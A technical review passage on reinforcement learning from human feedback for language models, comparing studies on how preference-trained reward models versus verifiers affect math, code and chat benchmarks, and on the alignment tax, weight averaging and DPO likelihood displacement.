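RLHF and RLVR usually differ in both their prompts and their reward, so comparing two finished models doesn't show which difference matters. Yin and colleagues varied one at a time. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter Alibaba model that had not been post-trained. Every run used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces answers that beat the prediction. Every run also made 15 passes over 5,000 prompts, with a limit of 3,072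 tokens per answer and no KL penalty.

One pool of prompts held competition mathematics problems, and another held questions from several subjects, mostly scientific, with reference answers. The third held chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, although 24% concerned technology and computing. Yin and colleagues computed the reward with either a verifier or the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored responses without a reference answer. Chat requests have no reference answer, so only the reward model could score them.

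| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
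| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All figures are percentages. The AIME column averages the exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and AlpacaEval 2 is the length-controlled version.

Training on chat requests did almost as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as training on mathematics with a verifier. Training with the verifier did better on the AIME, whose problems are harder, but by less than one problem per exam.

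Subjective quality depended much more on the choice of prompts and reward. No verifier run scored above 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2. More data of the same kind doesn't seem to help, since General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, scored 30.3%. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with the questions from several subjects. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model has more differences to score when good answers can vary in more than the final result.

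Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%. This is probably partly because the model learned to finish its answers, which helps with both mathematics and conversation. Before this training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard answers reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% afterward.

The reward model did the clearest harm on MBPP, where the chat run ended 4.7 points below the verifier run on mathematics, and all three reward-model runs in the table trailed both verifier runs. The gap opened late in training. The chat run still scored 61.1% on MBPP after ten passes over the prompts, then fell to 56.4% over the last five while its AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1% to 61.2%. The reward-model run on mathematics also declined, from 62.7% after one pass to 57.6% at the end. This looks like mild overoptimization, but it isn't inevitable, since a chat run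 with a smaller reward model from the same family reached 61.4%.

Yin and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through post-training.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 14.2 |
| with mathematics and a verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 35.6 |
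| with chat and the reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 20.8 |
| with mathematics and a verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 23.3 |
| with chat and the reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 35.1 |

The larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, except that the chat run scored higher on the AIME. With Llama, chat training again did about as well as training with the verifier on MATH500 and HumanEval, but neither method improved the model much. The 3.6-point gain on MATH500 amounts to 18 of 500 problems. All the large gains in this study came from models that had never been trained to act as assistants.

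### Gains after supervised fine-tuning

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models had much less to learn about answering questions. Before any reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them on millions of worked answers, most of them from versions of DeepSeek-R1. They then applied RLHF with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and no prompts on mathematics or competitive programming. The models write out long reasoning before they answer, though one of the 8B models, called "unified", can also answer directly.

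| Benchmark | 8B | 8B unified | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |

The same stage sharply lowered scores on strict instruction following, but it produced 72 to 80% of the total LiveCodeBench improvement from the whole sequence of reinforcement learning stages, even though another stage trained directly on programming contests with test suites. RLHF came earlier, which makes it look more effective here, because whichever stage comes first can fix the easiest problems. In mathematics, the later stage with a mathematics verifier raised the 8B models' AIME 2025 scores by another 7 to 8 points, well above what RLHF had added.

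Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found smaller and less even gains. They made two versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one that answered directly and one that wrote out its reasoning first. They fine-tuned each version on about 6,000 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained it on about 7,500 real user requests with an earlier Skywork reward model.

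With GRPO, chat training raised MATH-500 scores over the fine-tuned starting point in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 21.8 points. The largest gains mostly made up for points lost in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% as Meta released it, dropped to 28.8% after fine-tuning on Gemini's answers, and reached 50.6% after chat training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 74.6% to 54.0% and recovered only to 65.8%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, chat training lowered the score in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 2.5 points.

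Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the Llama base model on mathematics with a verifier. For the version that answered directly, chat training raised the MATH-500 score from 13.0% to 18.8% and mathematics training raised it to 21.5%, so the gain from chat training was about two thirds as large. For the version that reasoned first, chat training added 0.6 points and mathematics training added 5.9. Mathematics training slightly lowered AlpacaEval scores, while chat training raised them by about 20 points, a sharper asymmetry than in Yin and colleagues' study.

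### Correctness in the preference score

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some of what makes an answer correct. Their results on mathematics prompts fit this idea. When they trained on the same problems in the same order, MATH500 scores rose 7.2 points with the reward model and 8.2 with the verifier. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and its annotators checked facts and ran code, so a positive covariance between its scores and correctness would not be surprising.

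This explanation works less well for the chat run. Only about 220 of its 5,000 prompts concerned mathematics, yet it improved MATH500 performance slightly more than the run in which the reward model scored only mathematics. The reward model's skill at grading solutions can't be the main cause if there were hardly any solutions to grade. It could score more general qualities in every answer, such as whether the answer addressed the question, was coherent and came to an end.

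Bhaskar and colleagues also found that a better reward model did not always lead to more correct answers. They trained the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B with three different reward models and tested it on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where it had scored 61.1% before reinforcement learning. It scored 61.7% after training with their default reward model and 54.6% with ArmoRM, a weaker one. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2 produced the best chat scores but the lowest MMLU-Redux score, 47.7%. The model trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 had not simply lost its knowledge, because it improved from 30.5% to 33.7% on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Yin and colleagues also used the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and saw gains on almost every benchmark.

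### Abilities the model already had

Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability it already had, rather than teaching it a new one. The best evidence for elicitation here is how quickly the gains came. A run of one pass over the chat prompts, with four batches of 1,024 answers and 16 parameter updates, raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 77.2%, about three quarters of the final gain. A model seems unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 4,096 answers to requests that were mostly about other things. The AlpacaEval score had risen only from 4.3% to 7.9% by then, so the improvement in mathematics came well before most of the improvement in subjective quality.

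Yin and colleagues also report runs with fewer prompts. With 1,000 chat prompts, the model reached 83.5% on HumanEval, matching its score with 5,000, and 76.4% on MATH500. They conclude that 1,000 prompts are enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks, while open-ended quality keeps improving with more. This somewhat overstates the MATH500 result, where 1,000 prompts produced 63% of the full gain, not far from the 54% on AlpacaEval, an open-ended benchmark. The smaller runs also had fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of less data from that of less training.

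If training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, the untrained model should catch up when given many attempts. The pass@k results, pooled over 90 AIME problems, partly match this prediction.

| Model | 1 attempt | 2 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.7 | 12.1 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| with chat and the reward model | 11.7 | 16.6 | 26.9 | 36.7 |
| with mathematics and a verifier | 14.3 | 19.2 | 28.4 | 38.9 |

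With two attempts, the untrained model solves slightly more problems than the chat-trained model does with one. The chat-trained model's relative advantage shrinks from about 50% with one attempt to 10% with 32, as expected if training elicits ability the model already had. On the pooled problems, the untrained model still trails by three problems after 32 attempts, but on the 2026 exam alone, both the chat-trained and verifier-trained models fall behind it. These results fit elicitation well but don't rule out a small amount of new ability.

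Elicitation would also explain the weak Llama results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and work through problems, so either reward had less unused ability to bring out.

### Fewer unfinished answers

According to Wang and colleagues, RLHF improved reasoning in large part because it made their models less verbose and less repetitive. A model that repeats itself until it reaches its token limit gets no credit for an answer it might have found. Small and medium-sized models at that stage of training left 15 to 20% of their AIME solutions unfinished with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

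The reward discouraged long reasoning, perhaps more than bad reasoning. The reward model scored only the final answer, unless the reasoning hadn't ended within 12,000 tokens. In that case it scored the unfinished text, usually low. RLHF therefore partly trained the model to finish within the limit. On LiveCodeBench, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens after RLHF and solved more problems at every level of difficulty.

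Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't always raise its accuracy. The next training stage, on instruction following, cut the unified model's reasoning on the same benchmark by another 20%, but accuracy fell by half a point. Shorter reasoning may still explain the gain from RLHF, because RLHF may already have removed most of the wasted text. Counting how many of the programs that failed before RLHF came from unfinished answers would test this better.

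In Yin and colleagues' study, typical MATH500 solutions did not get much shorter. The median length was 466 tokens for the untrained model and between 433 and 557 for the trained ones. But the median can stay about the same even if far fewer answers run on until they hit the length limit. On Arena-Hard, the untrained model's median was 613 tokens, although its mean was 1,444 and 25.6% of its answers hit the limit. Chat training cut the share that hit the limit to 1.4%. Yin and colleagues don't report this share for MATH500, so a similar drop could account for part of the gain there too.

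### Better formatting

Yin and colleagues analyzed errors on MATH500 and found that better formatting accounts for only one point of the chat run's 7.6-point gain. They attribute the rest to better reasoning, but they also count answers that loop or merely restate the problem as reasoning errors. The analysis is therefore strong evidence that formatting alone does not explain the gain, but weaker evidence about whether the steps of a typical solution improved.

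Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, shows why the choice of benchmark matters. Many scoring programs look for the final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it. Lyu compared base models with versions that other developers had trained on mathematics with a verifier. He scored the same outputs once with public scoring programs and once with a program that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public programs and 4.0 with Lyu's. Overall, 82% of the gain measured with the public programs came from where the model wrote its answer. When separate language models read the responses in place of Lyu's program, the figure was 77%.

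On MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, both the base and the trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, and there was almost no formatting gain when programs read only the box. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' analysis. The multiple-choice results deserve more suspicion because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 10.1% to 19.2% on GPQA-Diamond with chat training, and both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing. Lyu's figure comes from 7B models, though, and almost none of the gain came from formatting in a 32B model with a different training recipe.

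For code, Yin and colleagues did no comparable error analysis, and some of their scores look suspicious. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 32.9% to 90.2% on HumanEval, but its starting score was well below the 58.5% of a smaller model in the same family. The larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at programming. It probably had trouble with the test's chat-style instructions. If so, much of the 57-point gain came from learning how to respond. This is less of a concern for LiveCodeBench, since NVIDIA had already trained its models on over two million worked programming answers before RLHF.

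### Gains from random rewards

Qwen models can improve on mathematics benchmarks even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. A gain of 7.6 points from training on a preference score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the score is informative.

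Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO. Training usually stops pushing up a token's probability within a batch once it has grown by a fraction $\varepsilon$, so the largest increase is about

$$\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\le \varepsilon\,\pi_{\text{old}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with 80% probability can gain 16 percentage points, while a token with 1% probability can gain only 0.2. Random rewards may then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it does. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, spurious rewards raised the share of solutions that use code this way from about 65% to over 90%.

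Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, found little benefit or even harm for a Llama model, and argued that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and that only correct rewards gave stable gains on uncontaminated problems. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reply that random rewards can also help Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba model, so contamination can't fully explain the gains. They also calculate that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal.

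A low starting score can also inflate gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models do much worse when testers put the question in the official chat format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model prompted with a few worked examples, since adding them requires no training.

Most of these problems could affect Yin and colleagues' main experiment. It used Qwen base models, a MATH benchmark and PPO with clipping at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and it included no run with random rewards. Random scores might have produced much of the same improvement, and comparing a verifier with a reward model can't rule that out. The Llama runs avoid the Qwen family, but their gains are too small to be conclusive.

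The AIME results are better evidence that the gains are real. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 exam. In Yin and colleagues' study, chat training improved accuracy with few attempts on all three exams. Alibaba released Qwen3 before the 2026 exam took place, so memorized answers can't explain the improvement there. The improvement averages only about one problem per exam. Bhaskar and colleagues' gains on Llama-3.1-8B are further evidence, since random rewards have mostly had little effect on Llama models.

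NVIDIA's results are the hardest to dismiss. Wang and colleagues made only one update for each batch of answers, so the old and new probabilities that the clipping rule compares were always equal, and clipping never took effect. Without clipping, random scores would not push the model in any consistent direction. The gain of 9 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench must therefore come partly from what the reward model scored, even if that was mainly whether an answer was complete and concise.

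### Model size, answer length and type of task

The models in these studies have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and larger models may have fewer abilities left for preference training to bring out. Yin and colleagues trained with short answers, without an extended reasoning mode, and ran most configurations only once. Bhaskar and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens per answer. NVIDIA's models reasoned at much greater length, but preference training raised the strongest one's AIME 2025 score by only 0.7 points.

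None of the three studies tested long tasks in which a model chooses its own actions, uses tools and recovers from mistakes. SWE-bench Verified comes closest, but Wang and colleagues used a fixed procedure to find the relevant files, prompt the model for repairs and test them. The model therefore did not have to plan the work or operate any tools.

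## Loss of skills during preference training

The RLHF stage that raised NVIDIA's programming scores also made the models much worse at following strict instructions. Researchers call a loss like this, where training for preferred behaviour lowers scores on capability benchmarks, an alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the average score on a set of general benchmarks before preference training minus the average afterward. Small gains on several benchmarks can offset a large loss on one in this average, so the individual scores matter too.

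Unlike overoptimization, an alignment tax can occur without a flawed preference score. Suppose a reward model judged advice perfectly, and a language model learned to give exactly the advice that people prefer. The changes that improved its advice could still worsen its French translations, because the model uses some of the same parameters for both tasks. In the terms used earlier, the inner product would then be negative. A better reward model would not prevent this. A KL penalty gives only indirect protection, because developers compute it on the training prompts and it doesn't measure drift on any others.

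### Early results and two remedies

Ouyang and colleagues found such losses in InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3, its starting point, on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Their remedy was to keep training on some of the original text during RLHF. They added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ from the pretraining data:

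$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

This greatly reduced the losses, though some remained, without making raters like the answers less. It also worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked this loss of skills through training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations and then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote several answers per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a test early in training would have missed that loss.

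They then compared ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added parameters. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

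A simple calculation suggests why a partial step can be a good tradeoff. Suppose the starting weights $\theta_0$ are near a peak for the old skill, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the full step taken. Performance changes slowly near a peak, so the loss of skill grows roughly with $\alpha^2$, while the gain in reward grows roughly with $\alpha$. Half the step then gives about half the gain in reward and about a quarter of the loss of skill.

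But the same calculation applies to stopping early, so it can't explain why averaging did better. Lin and colleagues propose that the models from before and after RLHF rely on partly different features of the text, and that the average can use both sets. This should help most in layers where the old and new tasks need similar features. In line with this, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so they developed a version of averaging that uses a different $\alpha$ for each part of the network.

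In Lin and colleagues' comparison, mixing in pretraining data did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. They suggest that the sample was too small, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Averaging also doesn't require that data, which many developers of open models never publish.

### Losses in recent reasoning models

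Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after each late stage of its training. The developers first used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of answers with and without written-out reasoning, so that users could switch between the two modes. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning to a wide range of general tasks. These are the scores with reasoning switched on:

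| Benchmark | After reasoning RL | After fine-tuning on both modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

The model lost 2.4 points on the AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench while gaining 7 on Arena-Hard. Most of the AIME loss came from the fine-tuning stage, which also taught the model to switch modes. The general reinforcement learning stage lowered the AIME score by only another half a point, far less than one problem is worth, and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points. That stage also improved tool use and instruction following, so the table doesn't show how much of the loss came from optimizing subjective quality.

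Qwen Team suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skills on hard problems, a loss they accepted in exchange for versatility. Wang and colleagues report that the Qwen developers later went back to separate reasoning and chat models, and that the reasoning models did significantly better than the combined models had in reasoning mode. This fits the idea that broader training weakens specialized skills, but the newer models may have had other advantages too.

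NVIDIA's models paid more, and on a different skill. These are their scores on IFEval, the test of program-checked instructions:

| Stage | 8B | 8B unified | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| After RLHF | 45.5 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| After RL on instruction following | 83.3 | 90.4 | 81.3 |

RLHF lowered the three models' IFEval scores by between 14 and 21 points. During the same stage, their scores rose slightly on IFBench, which also tests checkable instructions but uses different constraints. A general loss of instruction-following ability should have lowered both scores, so the damage seems to be specific to the kinds of instruction in IFEval. Qwen3's IFEval score rose during its general reinforcement learning stage, so broad reinforcement learning does not always harm this skill.

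The IFEval loss may also be only partly an alignment tax. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model favours qualities that conflict with strict instructions. If so, part of the loss comes from a flaw in the preference score, and a reward model that checked the constraints might prevent it. They propose this as future work.

The next stage more than restored the scores, but this doesn't show that the ability had survived RLHF. The two dedicated reasoning models trained for about 500 steps on the types of constraint that IFEval uses, and then for about 300 steps on other types. That could be enough to relearn the skill. A test after the first few dozen steps would better show how much of the skill remained after RLHF.

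### Turning preference training up and down

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a model in which users can adjust the strength of preference training after it has finished. They fine-tuned base models on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and then inserted a copy of the bottom layer in front of the original. The copy initially passed its input through unchanged. They then used DPO to train only this added layer on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which also supplied Yin and colleagues' chat prompts.

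To write an answer, the network runs once with the added layer and once without it. Each run produces a list of scores $h$ for the possible next tokens, and the two lists combine into one probability distribution:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[\kappa\,h_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\kappa)\,h_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the model before DPO, and $\kappa=1$ gives the model after it. Values above 1 move the model further in the same direction, and $\kappa=2$ approximates training with half the KL penalty. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GSM8K scores for Llama-3.1-8B in the last column.

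| $\kappa$ | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 | 54.7 |

With Qwen, each increase in $\kappa$ lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, by between 3.5 and 5 points. The gains on Arena-Hard shrank quickly, from 22 points for the first increase to none for the last, which still lowered GSM8K by 3.5 points. The GSM8K loss was close to proportional to $\kappa$, so small increases did more harm than the calculation for averaged weights would suggest, although Zhu and colleagues mixed the model's outputs, not its weights.

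Truthfulness instead rose by almost 5 points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which reward honesty along with helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference training can therefore improve one kind of checkable correctness and harm another in the same model. Llama's mathematics score first rose and then fell, so the size and even the direction of the effect also depend on the starting model.

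Zhu and colleagues froze the original layers, so DPO did not overwrite anything in them, and setting $\kappa$ back to zero restores the old model exactly. The mathematical knowledge was still in the network, but the added layer changed the inputs to the layers that held it. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the extra failures on GSM8K were wrong calculations or answers the scoring program couldn't read.

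After DPO, Qwen seems to have kept the ability to use earlier turns of a conversation but no longer did so by default. Its score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, fell from 7.0 out of 10 before DPO to 5.6 at $\kappa=2$. The UltraFeedback pairs contain only single-turn requests. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about cars in a company's parking lot, and the user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first. The model replied with a general list of popular car colours. When the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request, it gave the right order, but this is only one conversation.

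### Imitating answers and reinforcing the model's own

The training method can matter more than the topic. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a comparison in which base models did better than their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. Such a comparison combines the effects of every training stage between the two models. Yin and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, both starting from Qwen3-4B-Base.

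| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating chat answers | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| RL on chat prompts | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The model lost 25 points on MATH500 after imitating 5,000 chat conversations but gained almost 8 after reinforcement learning on chat prompts. The difference may partly reflect the data, since the conversations came from UltraChat and the reinforcement learning prompts from UltraFeedback. Imitation also halved the Arena-Hard score, so the loss in mathematics did not come with better chat. The model lost 6 points on MATH500 even when it imitated mathematics solutions, which suggests that much of the harm came from imitation rather than the subject of the conversations.

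The losses in mathematics that Bhaskar and colleagues saw after their instruction-tuned models imitated Gemini's answers support this reading.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on answers it has just written itself. To see the difference, treat each complete answer $y$ as one option with its own adjustable score $z_y$, where a higher score makes the answer more probable. If the example answers have the distribution $q$, one step of supervised fine-tuning pushes the score in proportion to

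$$q(y)-\pi_\theta(y),$$

while a step of reinforcement learning pushes it, on average, in proportion to

$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big).$$

If a model would write an answer only once in a million attempts, and that answer is the only example for its prompt, supervised fine-tuning pushes its probability up with almost full strength. Reinforcement learning barely changes it, because the average update is multiplied by that one-in-a-million probability. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly shifts probability among answers the model already tends to write. If all the model's answers earn the same reward, the average update is zero, whereas supervised fine-tuning continues until the model matches the examples.

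Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, during their sequence of reinforcement learning stages, a model that generates its own training answers keeps producing its old behaviours, and training reinforces those that still earn a good reward. They expect forgetting mainly when two stages use similar prompts but reward conflicting behaviour, which matches their IFEval results. Yin and colleagues found no forgetting of mathematics when they ran RLHF on chat after RLVR on mathematics, and the MATH500 score rose from 79.8% to 83.2%.

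However, on-policy training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its skills. InstructGPT lost skills during on-policy reinforcement learning, and Lin and colleagues also trained on answers that the current model had written. The argument about old habits covers only prompts that appear in training. If RLHF includes no translation prompts, it never rewards the model for translating well.

### How DPO can make a correct answer less likely

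DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, many of them written by other models. It can also lower the probability of the preferred answer, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

Preference training can make the preferred answer $y_w$ less probable because the loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between it and the rejected answer $y_l$. The gap widens if the preferred answer becomes more probable, but also if both answers become less probable and the rejected one falls faster.

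The gradient shows when this happens. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. As Kim and colleagues set out, each pair moves the parameters in the direction $\beta u\,(g_w-g_l)$, where the weight $u$ is larger when the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. For a small step of size $\eta$, the log-probabilities change by about

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)&\approx\eta\beta u\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\\
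\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)&\approx\eta\beta u\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The gap grows by $\eta\beta u\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the loss improves. But the preferred answer becomes less probable whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient, $g_l$, to be longer than the preferred answer's, $g_w$. If $g_l$ is twice as long, a cosine above 0.5 between them is enough.

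Preference training can easily weaken a model's mathematical skills, because a right and a wrong solution to the same problem often share most of their words and differ in one step. Training that makes the wrong solution less likely therefore also makes much of the right one less likely.

A difference in length can have the same effect. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average change in log-probability per token since the start of training, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the length of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\bar\ell$ their mean length. Kim and colleagues show that the gap $m$ splits into two parts:

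$$m=\bar r\,\Delta\ell+(\bar r_w-\bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 500, and every token in both loses 0.01 in log-probability. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's by 5. The gap between them grows by 3, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better, and the preferred answer is now 14% as probable as before.

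The lost probability has to go somewhere, and nothing in the loss sends it to a correct answer. Here is an invented example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, preferred in the pair | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong, rejected in the pair | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong, not in the pair | 30% | 79% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.57, which looks like progress, while the model's accuracy halves.

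A direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer probable:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

To first order, the preferred answer now gains probability as long as

$$\gamma>\beta u\left(\frac{g_w\cdot g_l}{\|g_w\|^2}-1\right).$$

At the start of training $u$ is 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, a rejected gradient twice as long as the preferred one and a cosine of 0.9 between them, any $\gamma$ above 0.04 is enough. The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, so it brings back the risks of imitation. It is safest when a verifier has confirmed that the preferred answer is correct. In general chat data, the preferred answer may only be the less faulty of two wrong ones, and the term would then train the model to reproduce its errors.

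Displacement may have contributed to the drop on GSM8K in Zhu and colleagues' DPO experiment, but it probably wasn't the main cause. It most directly affects the answers in the preference pairs, and probably few of those concern mathematics, which was rare in Yin and colleagues' sample from the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues don't report how the probability of correct solutions changed, which would test this directly.

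Evidence from programming is also indirect. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) reports a success rate of 60% for preference training on non-functional coding tasks, which concern qualities other than what a program does, but only 20% on functional ones. Instruction-tuned models had a catastrophic failure rate of 20%, compared with 0% for models that had only been pretrained. A tuned model has more skill to lose during preference training, and the Llama results in the previous section suggested that it also has less to gain.

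### Choosing preference pairs that do less damage

Kim and colleagues looked for the preference pairs that cause forgetting. They sorted a dataset of pairs by one property at a time, split it into groups from low to high expected risk, and trained a model on each group with DPO.

Forgetting increased most clearly with how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two answers, measured by average log-probability per token. When the model found both answers about equally likely, scores on the general benchmarks fell by only 0.08 points on average. In the next three groups, the loss rose to 0.37, 0.52 and 0.84 points. Kim and colleagues reason that the model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, though training on it still changes the weights, while a pair it ranks wrongly by a wide margin takes a large change to reverse. A big difference in length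 between the two answers also tended to increase forgetting, from 0.38 points in the least affected group to 1.77 in the third.

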